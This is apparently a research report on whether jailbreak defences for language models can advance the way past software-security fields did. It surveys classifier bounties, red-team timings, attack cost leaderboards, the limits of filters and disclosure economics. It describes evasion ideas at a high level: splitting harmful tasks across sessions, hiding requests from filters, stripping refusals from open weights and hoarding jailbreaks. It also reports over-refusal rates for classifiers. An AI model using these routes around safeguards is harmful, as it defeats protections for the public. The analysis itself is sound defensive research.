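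Account monitoring makes jailbreaking harder, since an attacker may lose the account while still searching for a jailbreak. Laboratory tests usually leave this obstacle out. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and runs a rapid-response programme around the clock. This is still repeated patching, but a company that hosts its own model can patch it for every user at once.

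### Two generations of constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude writes thousands of harmless and harmful examples from these rules, and other programs translate them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains the classifiers on the results. Published attacks are therefore useful as training material even if they add no new understanding.

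The constitution resembles a security property because it describes forbidden content without mentioning any attack. But the classifiers learn only an approximation of it from examples, so they are a mitigation.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a subject. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours on ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

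One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged its reply. As with the old Multics compiler, faulty code bypassed the check.

An improved version was much more practical. In Anthropic's test on machine-written jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

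In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak a protected model into answering eight questions. The model resisted 339 participants for five days. Over the next two days four of them obtained answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. Participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automated grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the contest.

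Universal jailbreaks matter most for projects with many steps. In the earlier programme, the most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker needs ten answers and has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues used a similar model, which also allowed for partial answers, to argue that the classifiers could reduce a non-expert's chances by several orders of magnitude.

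That conclusion depends heavily on how often the attacker can try. With three independent attempts at each question, the chance of getting a given answer rises to 94%, and the chance of getting all ten rises to 52%. Real attempts are not independent, because almost no one could get answers to some of the questions. Still, the calculation shows why it helps to ban people who keep trying.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that the original classifiers missed attacks in which the request and the reply each looked harmless alone. They built an "exchange" classifier that reads the two together. To save computation, they ran it only on conversations flagged by a check that needs less computation. In the final version, this first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to internal signals that the model already produces. The probe passes about 5.5%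 of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block the reply.

The table counts an attack as a serious flaw if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
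| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version clearly saves computation, using about 1% as much as running Claude Opus 4 by Anthropic's estimate. The gain in security is less certain because testers found so few serious flaws. If the final version were no better than the original, we would expect about 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, and testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time.

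Refusals fell by about a third, from the 0.073% of production traffic listed in the table for the original design to 0.05%. Anthropic also advertises an 87% fall, which is measured from a rate of 0.38%.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore miss what the best attackers can do. The researchers report no universal jailbreak for the final version after about 1,700 hours of testing.

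Someone using Claude through a website cannot see the probe's score, which makes an attack harder. Carlini and Wagner's strongest attacker, who defeated similar detectors for adversarial images, could see the detectors' scores. The probe's score would no longer be secret if the model's weights leaked.

Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks that got past the original classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. This benefit to defenders may be temporary. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes later Anthropic research in which the loss in performance had almost vanished in newer models.

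### Ten minutes, seven hours and $58

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models with expert red-teamers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. The red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for the earlier system in 10 minutes, but needed over seven hours for the later one. The earlier system had a publicly known weakness, while the later one required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

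The institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and safeguards have improved unevenly. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, says jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

More recent results mostly concern hacking. In 2026, the institute's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's then-newest chatbot. Because the earlier seven-hour result concerned a different subject, the shorter time doesn't show that defences had weakened.

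The pattern continued with OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the ones it received, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar methods.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared four companies' models in July 2026. The researchers, from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, combined publicly available techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous subjects.

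| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert design | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound for this search, so an attacker with $13,000 might still succeed. FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, and AISI had already broken GPT-5.6 by other means. The results are better evidence about the two weaker models. A company whose model can be broken with public techniques for less than $300 could copy defences that its competitors already use.

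The gap also limits what companies with better defenses can achieve, because someone refused by one model can try another. Timm and colleagues therefore propose a minimum standard for all leading models.

Safeguards have continued to improve since then. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage, since OpenAI says it built its fixed set of tests from attacks designed to beat earlier models. On OpenAI's biology tests, stricter training raised the share of severe requests that the model handled safely from 94.3% to 99.8%, but it also doubled wrongful refusals of harmless requests, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

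### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Hours of expert effort are a useful measure only while human experts are the main threat. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models imitate human red-teamers and attack other models, in more than 600 attacker-target pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers that scored higher on social-science questions also tended to succeed more often, which may mean that these attacks depend partly on persuasion.

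Panfilov and colleagues used these results to predict success from the capability gap, the difference in ability between attacker and target. If the pattern extends to people, human testers will find fewer jailbreaks as models overtake them, even if the models' safeguards stay the same. A failed human attack will then be weaker evidence of security. Attackers who use strong models won't face the same decline, so testers will need equally strong models.

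Franco (2026) used an attacker model against two of Anthropic's best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with no human expert directing it. The campaign started from a list of 7,826 harmful requests and produced 1,620 confirmed harmful answers from Opus and 702 from Fable. The attacker usually needed at most two rounds of refinement.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for either model. This is compatible with Franco's result, because Franco counted individual harmful answers in ten categories, while FAR.AI looked for techniques that worked reliably in a few heavily defended subjects. A model can resist those techniques and still give many harmful answers. A narrow jailbreak can also be serious. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Fable days after its launch.

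Developers should not wait for smarter models that can protect themselves. In data from a public competition, UK AISI found that models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into safeguards. It also warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it can converse in a language or code that its monitor doesn't understand. A cheap classifier can therefore become less effective when a company upgrades the model it monitors.

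### Limits on any outside filter

Two theoretical arguments suggest that better classifiers alone will never catch everything. In one, Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a user can split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. A burglar might ask how to move a heavy safe and, in another conversation, how a certain alarm works. Removal firms and homeowners ask the same questions, so a filter that judges each conversation separately can't block the burglar without also blocking them. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

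Some tasks are harder to split into separate questions than others. The attacker must know which parts to ask for and how to combine the answers, which is harder for a novice than for an expert. A company can also look for suspicious combinations of questions within one account, but it must then examine users' conversations more closely, and it won't catch someone who spreads the questions over several companies.

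*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball and colleagues, proves limits on filters without access to the model's internals. Cryptographers can lock a message so that opening it takes a known amount of computation. If a model can do that much computation and its input filter can't, the filter has no efficient way to distinguish a locked harmful request from a locked harmless one. Ball and colleagues also show that filtering the model's output is computationally infeasible in some cases. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, similar to those behind secure communication.

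These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a filter that stops nearly all the attacks people actually try. A filter could also reject every message it can't read, though it would then block some harmless ones. The proof assumes a filter without access to the model's internal signals, so it doesn't cover a probe that reads them. It doesn't show that such a probe will work, but it gives developers a reason to prefer one to an ever larger list of forbidden inputs.

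### Removing the knowledge

A filter is also useless if the attacker can switch it off. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers or account monitoring, and can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. The developer can't patch downloaded copies. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed systems.

Developers can instead remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. UK AISI saw early evidence that the method could prevent harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but was unsure how precisely it could target the harmful abilities.

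In October 2026 UK AISI reported tests on open-weight protein models. Filtering the training data was effective and selective, but its effects did not necessarily survive retraining. An attacker who has the missing data may be able to put the knowledge back. This is still harder than removing a refusal, because the attacker must first find suitable data, whereas a model that refuses already has the knowledge. But filtering offers little protection if the attacker can find the missing information elsewhere and include it in a prompt.

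Hacking may be a particularly hard subject to remove because it draws on ordinary programming skills. Removing enough material to prevent it might also make the model worse at writing and repairing software.

Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on closed models can keep an ability from attackers. UK AISI found that two leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the delay that strong safeguards can create. During a delay of a few months, software makers could use the closed models to find and repair many of their own vulnerabilities before attackers had an equally capable model without safeguards.

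## Who produces exploit papers, what rewards them, and what automation changes

Filters and better training stop many old jailbreaks, but researchers still have good reasons to publish new ones. A researcher can alter a known attack, test it quickly and report the result as a single percentage. A defence takes longer to develop because it must leave the model useful and withstand adaptive attacks, which Schwinn and colleagues say still require a lot of human effort for language models. Another researcher may then publish an attack that breaks the defence, as happened to nearly all the re-examined image defences.

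### What papers, bounties and tests reward

Schwinn and colleagues complain that academic research favours record attack scores on companies' closed models over work that others can reproduce and compare. The scores often can't be compared either. Fang and colleagues cite two attacks whose original papers reported success rates of 82.2% and 88% on different models and requests.

Academic standards can be stricter than this. According to Carlini and colleagues, academics who research image defences usually don't count breaking a single defence as a contribution. Attack papers tend to identify a new kind of failure and show that it affects many defences.

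Bug bounties pay for individual flaws, and the amounts they pay influence what people report. The bounty for curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. In LWN's account, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, thought this was why people labelled every report critical. Anthropic's bounty reserved its top prize for a universal jailbreak, which gave people less reason to submit narrow variants. A company that buys an exploit still may not learn why it works.

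A manufacturer's own security team has more reason to look for a cause shared by many exploits, because the manufacturer pays for every later patch. Microsoft and Google, for example, have counted the memory errors in their software. But a manufacturer can refuse an expensive redesign, and outsiders may never see what the team found.

Government institutes don't need novelty either. The UK AI Security Institute can test each new model and publish how long its experts took to break it, while keeping the method secret. That gives companies a reason to improve, though the institute depends on their cooperation to test models before release.

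### The dispute over finding flaws one at a time

Software researchers had a similar argument twenty years ago. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) questioned whether finding and publishing flaws made software safer. Publication alerts attackers as well as owners, and many owners take months to install a patch. A flaw that its finder keeps secret does harm only if an attacker discovers it independently.

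Suppose the probability of that is *p*. Attacks before the flaw becomes public would cost C_priv, and attacks afterwards would cost C_pub. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if:

> p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks would cost a quarter as much as the public ones, *p* must be above 80%.

The value of *p* depends on how many flaws a program has. If it has only a few, other people will soon find the same ones, and discoveries will become rarer. Rescorla looked for such a decline in a US government database. He studied four operating systems individually, including Windows NT 4.0 and FreeBSD 4.0, and found no clear decline in any. He then dated 1,391 flaws from a larger set of programs by the earliest version affected. Among those introduced from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even when he pooled the data in a way that exaggerated any decline,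 he estimated that half of a program's flaws would be undiscovered after about two and a half years.

Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort people were putting into finding flaws, but acknowledged that the data were in "quite bad shape". He could not measure how hard people had searched, and the database often omitted older versions with the same flaw. He also limited his argument to new instances of known classes and thought research into new classes might well be worthwhile.

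That exception covers much of what his critics valued. Rescorla (2004) replied on a mailing list to Ariel Waissbein of Core Security, who had argued that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and builds a theory around them.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter repeated the test in *Milk or Wine* on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They reasoned that if OpenBSD wasn't running out of flaws, less careful projects probably weren't either. OpenBSD also publishes every change to its code, so they could trace each flaw to the version that introduced it.

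They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 of which were already present in the first version they studied. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws.

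The decline was slow, since half the old flaws in the study took more than two and a half years to find. It may also partly reflect waning interest in old code, because Ozment and Schechter could measure effort no better than Rescorla could. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) later found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so a falling count may simply mean fewer people are working on the problem.

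Ozment and Schechter also sometimes had to count several flaws as one when a supplier fixed them in a single update, which may have exaggerated the decline. But they ignored severity, so they gave OpenBSD no credit for mitigations that made its remaining flaws less dangerous. A decline in an unusually careful project also doesn't show that flaws were running out elsewhere.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. The study analysed 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities and 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities. Both programs became more secure over time, but recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones.

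Finding flaws one at a time can therefore make old code safer, but it takes years, and flaws in new code can cancel the gain. The decline in Android's flaws came after its developers had also changed how they wrote new code. Jailbreaks are harder to fix this way because blocking one often leaves the underlying weakness in place.

### Keeping records of flaws in AI models

Nobody outside an AI company could repeat the OpenBSD study on its chatbot. Ozment and Schechter needed to know when each flaw entered the code and when developers fixed it. AI companies change closed systems without notice, so outsiders usually can't find out either date. Software flaws also have shared CVE numbers, so researchers can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. If a jailbreak works on several companies' chatbots, each company may give it a different name or none.

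In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed borrowing several practices from software security: a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who report them in good faith, and a way to pass each report to every company affected. AI companies' own schemes, such as Anthropic's bounties and OpenAI's rapid-response programme, mainly deal with reports about each company's own products.

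Shared ID numbers would make it easier to spot duplicates and see which companies had responded. Researchers would still have to agree on the cause of two jailbreaks before counting them as the same flaw. A CVE record can list a faulty function and the version that fixed it, whereas a jailbreak may work on one attempt in five, and retraining may make it succeed less often without eliminating it.

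The system for cataloguing software vulnerabilities is also under strain. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports that submissions of new CVE records rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST, the US standards agency, now adds severity scores and other details only to the records it considers most critical. A similar register for jailbreaks could fill up even faster, because people can produce variants so easily.

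Openness also carries a risk. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but they develop the fix in public, so an agent may work out the flaw before users have the fix.

### Jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves

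A complete record of published jailbreaks would still omit any that attackers were saving. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a capable attacker may do better to wait, because using a jailbreak makes it easier for the AI company to find and block, and a more capable model next year would do more valuable work for the attacker.

The essay turns this into a simple calculation. Suppose the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every *h* months. Suppose also that the model's abilities double every τ months, and that each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker could gain. The expected value of waiting *t* months, compared with a value of 1 today, is:

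> 2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)

This is highest when *t* is h/ln 2 − τ, or when *t* is zero if that number is negative. METR, a research group that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, has measured a doubling time of about 4.3 months. With that figure, waiting increases the expected gain only if the half-life is longer than about three months. If the half-life is a year, the best wait is about 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected gain.

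Nobody has a good estimate of the half-life. For secret software flaws, the essay cites a median survival of about five years. With that figure, the formula gives a wait of nearly seven years, so it is unwise to take the model literally over long periods. Jailbreaks probably have shorter lives because companies keep retraining their models and changing their filters. The calculation also assumes that companies respond to the attacks they discover and that attackers plan ahead, though a criminal who wants money this month would not wait.

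The essay also suggests that many skilled attackers haven't started jailbreaking because current models are too weak for their purposes. If so, published attacks come disproportionately from researchers and hobbyists, and success rates based on them could make safeguards look stronger than they are. There is little direct evidence that attackers are hoarding jailbreaks, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that public jailbreaks represent what the best attackers have.

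### Agents that break image defences

AI agents can now do some of the work of producing attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested this with AutoAdvExBench, in which an agent receives the description and code of an image defence and must produce altered images that defeat it. A program can check the result by measuring the classifier's accuracy on those images.

One agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten published methods in a simple form. It broke only 13% of 51 implementations in ordinary research code. Another model broke more of the research code (21%) but fewer of the course versions (54%). Results on the course versions were therefore a poor guide to which model would do better on research code.

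Researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, and the models might have seen these in training. But when Carlini and colleagues gave an agent the relevant attack paper, its success rate did not improve significantly. This suggests the agents found it harder to carry out an attack in unfamiliar code than to think of one.

These results are from early 2025, and models have since become much better at working with large programs, so the 13% figure doesn't show what agents can do now. Jailbreaking can also be automated, as Franco's 2026 campaign against two Claude models showed, though a jailbreak's success is harder to verify.

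### The flood of software flaws in 2026

AI has had its largest effect so far on ordinary software. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by mid-November VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 new CVE records for the year, and the statistics site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664. CVE.ICU's total for all of 2025 was 48,150. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to searches with AI. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the best-known programme of this kind, accounted for only 442 records.

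Repairs have been harder to speed up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Anthropic had announced more than 23,000 findings from Glasswing when VulnCheck could trace only 126 published CVE records to them. The gap shows how far findings can outnumber the flaws that anyone has confirmed and published. It doesn't measure wasted work, because some findings may have been awaiting repair and others may not have been vulnerabilities.

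At curl, the work accumulates in reviewing reports. The project closed its bug bounty in February 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that junk then stopped being a problem, but reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, about 15–16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities.

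In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes the new reports as easy to generate and hard to process. They rarely include a fix, and each takes hours or days to assess, although fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Better reports take longer to check than obvious nonsense. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record similar concerns about volunteers and small teams, and a call for organisations that depend on their software to provide money and patches.

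Hurried repairs can cause trouble too. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July. It also links the rush to patch with November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, among others.

So far, exploitation has grown more slowly than the catalogue of known flaws. The Next Web reports that the number of published CVEs grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by 10%. The exploited share fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Of 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted searches, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Some exploitation may go unnoticed, and attackers may use recent flaws later.

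Automation also changes Rescorla's calculation. Stenberg says curl receives duplicate reports because several people run the same tools on it. If defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools can probably find them too, so *p* must be higher than it was in 2004. That strengthens the case for reporting and fixing a flaw instead of keeping quiet. But agents that can quickly build an exploit from a patch raise C_pub, the cost of attacks after publication. Publishing therefore does the most good when owners can install the patch quickly.

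### A poor paper and a useful test

Automation can also turn published jailbreaks into tests. Fang and colleagues built a system in which AI agents read a jailbreak paper, write the attack as a small program and check it against the original description. The system averaged 28.2 minutes per attack across 30 attacks, or about 14 hours in total. For eight of them, it had only the paper and no original code.

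At that price, another rewording of a known attack deserves little credit as research unless it reveals something new about the flaw, and Rando gives authors the same advice. A new rewording can still help keep a test current, especially since the ranking of attacks can change between models. On GPT-4, methods that adapted to the target's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45% for methods that tried many independent versions. On GPT-5.1, the adaptive methods succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the independent ones.

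A hundred near-copies of one attack would add little to such a test and could distort its average. Testers also need to keep some attacks private so that developers can't just train a model to pass. Fang and colleagues have opened their leaderboard to submissions, so researchers can send in a working variant without writing a paper about it.

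## Signs that separate the two paths, applied to jailbreak research

An up-to-date set of jailbreaks can show which attacks still work, but not whether researchers are getting closer to a fix. The four earlier histories suggest seven signs that may help us judge that progress.

1. Property: can people state what must never happen without naming an attack? If so, two engineers who apply the statement to the same event should agree on whether it broke the rule.
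2. Prediction: has a classification of known attacks led researchers to attacks nobody had seen?
3. Enforcement point: is there a component that checks the property and that the attacker can't influence?
4. Later variants: has one fix stopped attacks that people published after it?
5. Adaptive attacks: do defences keep most of their claimed protection when outsiders who understand them attack?
6. Affordable fix: do builders adopt the fix when nobody forces them to?
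7. New systems: do recent systems contain fewer flaws of this kind than older ones that received similar scrutiny?

These signs, and all the scores and verdicts below, are inferences from the histories. None of the researchers cited here proposed them. Two of the signs, later variants and new systems, are also the tests used at the start of this report to define an advance, so they can confirm an advance but not predict one.

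### Lakatos on progress and decline

The prediction sign resembles a test that the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) for judging whole research programmes rather than single theories. Supporters of a programme protect its central claims by adjusting other assumptions. Every programme faces facts it can't explain, so a few failures don't condemn it. A progressive programme produces surprising predictions that turn out to be true, such as Halley's use of Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return. In a degenerating programme, people devise theories only to fit what they already know.

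A classification of attacks can degenerate in the same way if researchers merely add a category whenever somebody publishes a new attack. Canella and colleagues' tree of Spectre and Meltdown attacks was progressive because its gaps led them to six new attacks. Wei and colleagues' two explanations of jailbreaks also led to attacks that nobody had published.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment that a known fact can count as a successful prediction if the theory was not devised to explain it. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests, then saw signs that an older jailbreak worked partly by suppressing it. By Zahar's standard, this supports their explanation even though the jailbreak was already known.

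Lakatos also criticised research programmes that end up solving only problems of their own making. He thought this had happened to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories and ended up analysing draws of coloured balls from an urn. Research on image classifiers runs a similar risk if it keeps improving accuracy against changes of up to 8 brightness levels, a limit that few real attackers need to stay within.

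Such judgements can be wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that research attributing group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that scores had risen greatly between generations, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos warned that a programme might need decades before making progress.

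His friend Paul Feyerabend raised a more basic objection. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if they need not, the label makes no practical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this problem unsolved. A funder can partly avoid the problem by moving some money between projects without closing a field.

### Scores for the four histories

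| Sign | SQL injection | Memory safety | Speculative execution | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Yes: input never changes the command's structure | Yes: no pointer reaches outside its object's bounds or lifetime | Meltdown yes: no instruction receives forbidden data. Spectre partly: contracts cover only some processors | Partly: exact for small brightness changes, but not for "looks the same" |
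| Prediction | Weak: the 2006 definition fitted known attacks but wasn't used to find new ones | Partly: a graph of attacks exposed weaknesses on graphics processors | Yes: gaps in the tree led to six attacks | Partly: spoiled gradients identified many weak defences |
| Enforcement point | Yes: the database parses the command before it receives the input | Yes: the compiler and run-time checks, outside `unsafe` code | Meltdown yes: the processor withholds the data. Spectre no: the processor can't tell what is secret | No: the network under attack makes the judgement |
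| Later variants | Yes: old parameterised queries stop newer attacks | Yes for safe languages, no for most mitigations | Meltdown mostly. Spectre no | Partly: adversarial training held, but most defences failed |
| Adaptive attacks | Yes: knowing the design doesn't help | Yes for safe code, no for most mitigations | Meltdown mostly. Spectre no: several patches fell in turn | Mostly no: 30 of 32 re-examined defences lost protection |
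| Affordable fix | Yes for new code, less so for old | Yes since Rust | Meltdown yes. Spectre no: waiting at every test is too slow | No: training is expensive and ordinary accuracy falls |
| New systems | Probably, on sites built with modern frameworks | Yes: Android's memory flaws fell steeply | Meltdown yes. Spectre no | Slowly: errors under attack fell from 54% to 26% |

These cases are best separated by whether they have an enforcement point, a place where the system can enforce a security property. SQL injection, memory safety and Meltdown have one, while Spectre and adversarial examples do not. A clearly defined property helps but isn't enough, because most image defences failed even when attackers had to stay within an exact limit on brightness changes.

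Prediction is the worst sign for telling the two paths apart. Spectre has the most productive classification but still has no general fix, whereas the fix for SQL injection came before any classification. Lakatos's test can therefore show that researchers understand the attacks without showing that anyone can stop them.

### What people could have known earlier

The next table scores the same fields using only what people knew at an early date.

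| Sign | SQL injection, 2000 | Memory safety, 2013 | Speculative execution, 2019 | Adversarial examples, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Implied by the advice, but not yet defined | Yes | Meltdown yes, Spectre no | Only a narrow version |
| Prediction | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Enforcement point | Yes in some databases | Yes | Meltdown yes, Spectre no | No |
| Later variants | Too early to tell | Yes for safe languages, no for most mitigations | Promising for Meltdown, no for Spectre | Too early to tell |
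| Adaptive attacks | Little tested | Most mitigations failed | Many Spectre defences failed | Most defences failed |
| Affordable fix | Yes for new code | No | Meltdown yes, Spectre no | No |
| New systems | Too early to tell | Little sign of it | Meltdown yes, Spectre no | Too early to tell |

A forecaster using these scores would have predicted progress on SQL injection and Meltdown, and a stall on Spectre and adversarial examples. All four forecasts would have been broadly right, although progress on SQL injection took much longer than predicted.

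A forecast made in 2013 would have wrongly predicted a stall in memory safety, two years before the first stable version of Rust. Full memory safety for C was possible at the time but far too slow, and builders wouldn't accept even much smaller slowdowns. According to Szekeres and colleagues, most 32-bit Linux distributions randomised the addresses of libraries but not of main programs, because randomising main programs slowed them by about 10% on average.

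Four correct forecasts out of five is only one more than somebody would have got by always predicting an advance, since three of the five problems advanced. Counting adversarial examples as a stall is also debatable, because adversarial training did improve slowly.

In all these cases, people could judge early on the property, the enforcement point and the burden of the fix. Adaptive attacks provided useful evidence as soon as someone ran them. Evidence about later variants and new systems usually took years to emerge. The memory-safety case suggests that a heavy burden is a less permanent obstacle than the lack of an enforcement point, because a new tool can make the fix practical.

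### Cross-site scripting, solved at Google

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is closely related to SQL injection. It occurs when a website inserts one person's text into a page and another person's browser runs that text as a program. *Securing the Tangled Web*, an account of Google's work on the problem, gives the example of a photo-sharing site that displays album titles. An attacker hides a script in a title, and the script acts with the privileges of anyone who views the title.

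The CERT Coordination Center's *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* (2000) publicised the danger of cross-site scripting in February 2000. Two days later, Hollebeek (2000), in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, corrected the misconception that it was a single bug. People therefore knew early on that they faced a whole class of bugs. They could also state the required property, that a visitor's text must never run as a script, and escaping the text seemed easy. From these signs, one would have expected rapid progress.

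In 2012, one large Google application had 31 recorded cross-site scripting (XSS) bugs. Programmers found escaping hard because the right method depends on where the text goes. In ordinary page text they must replace characters such as angle brackets, but in a link they must also check that the address isn't a script. A large application may have thousands of places where text reaches a page, and a mistake in one of them can be enough to let an attacker run a script.

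Google's remedy resembled its strict database interface. Its page-building tools escape text automatically unless it has a special type, such as `SafeHtml`, which only a small amount of reviewed code can create. The application with 31 bugs switched to these tools in early 2013 and had four bugs in the year to mid-2014. *Securing the Tangled Web* describes such counts as anecdotal, since changes in the code or in developers' training could also have affected them.

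Later evidence is stronger. According to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, each large Google application used to have tens of XSS flaws a year, while all the applications built on the safer frameworks now have a low single-digit number combined. Google also helped add a similar check, Trusted Types, to browsers. The Daily Swig quotes a company report that found no XSS arising in browser-side code in the applications that had adopted Trusted Types.

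Google cites XSS as a class that this approach has eliminated, which is nearly true of its own newer applications. But XSS ranks first on MITRE's 2025 list, one place above SQL injection. Google can build the safe method into tools that thousands of its developers use. Others can use browser protections, which W3C's *How to protect your Web applications from XSS* describes as effective but difficult to configure. The signs mislead here if a method counts as "affordable" when only one unusually capable company can adopt it.

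### Malware signatures and a different rule

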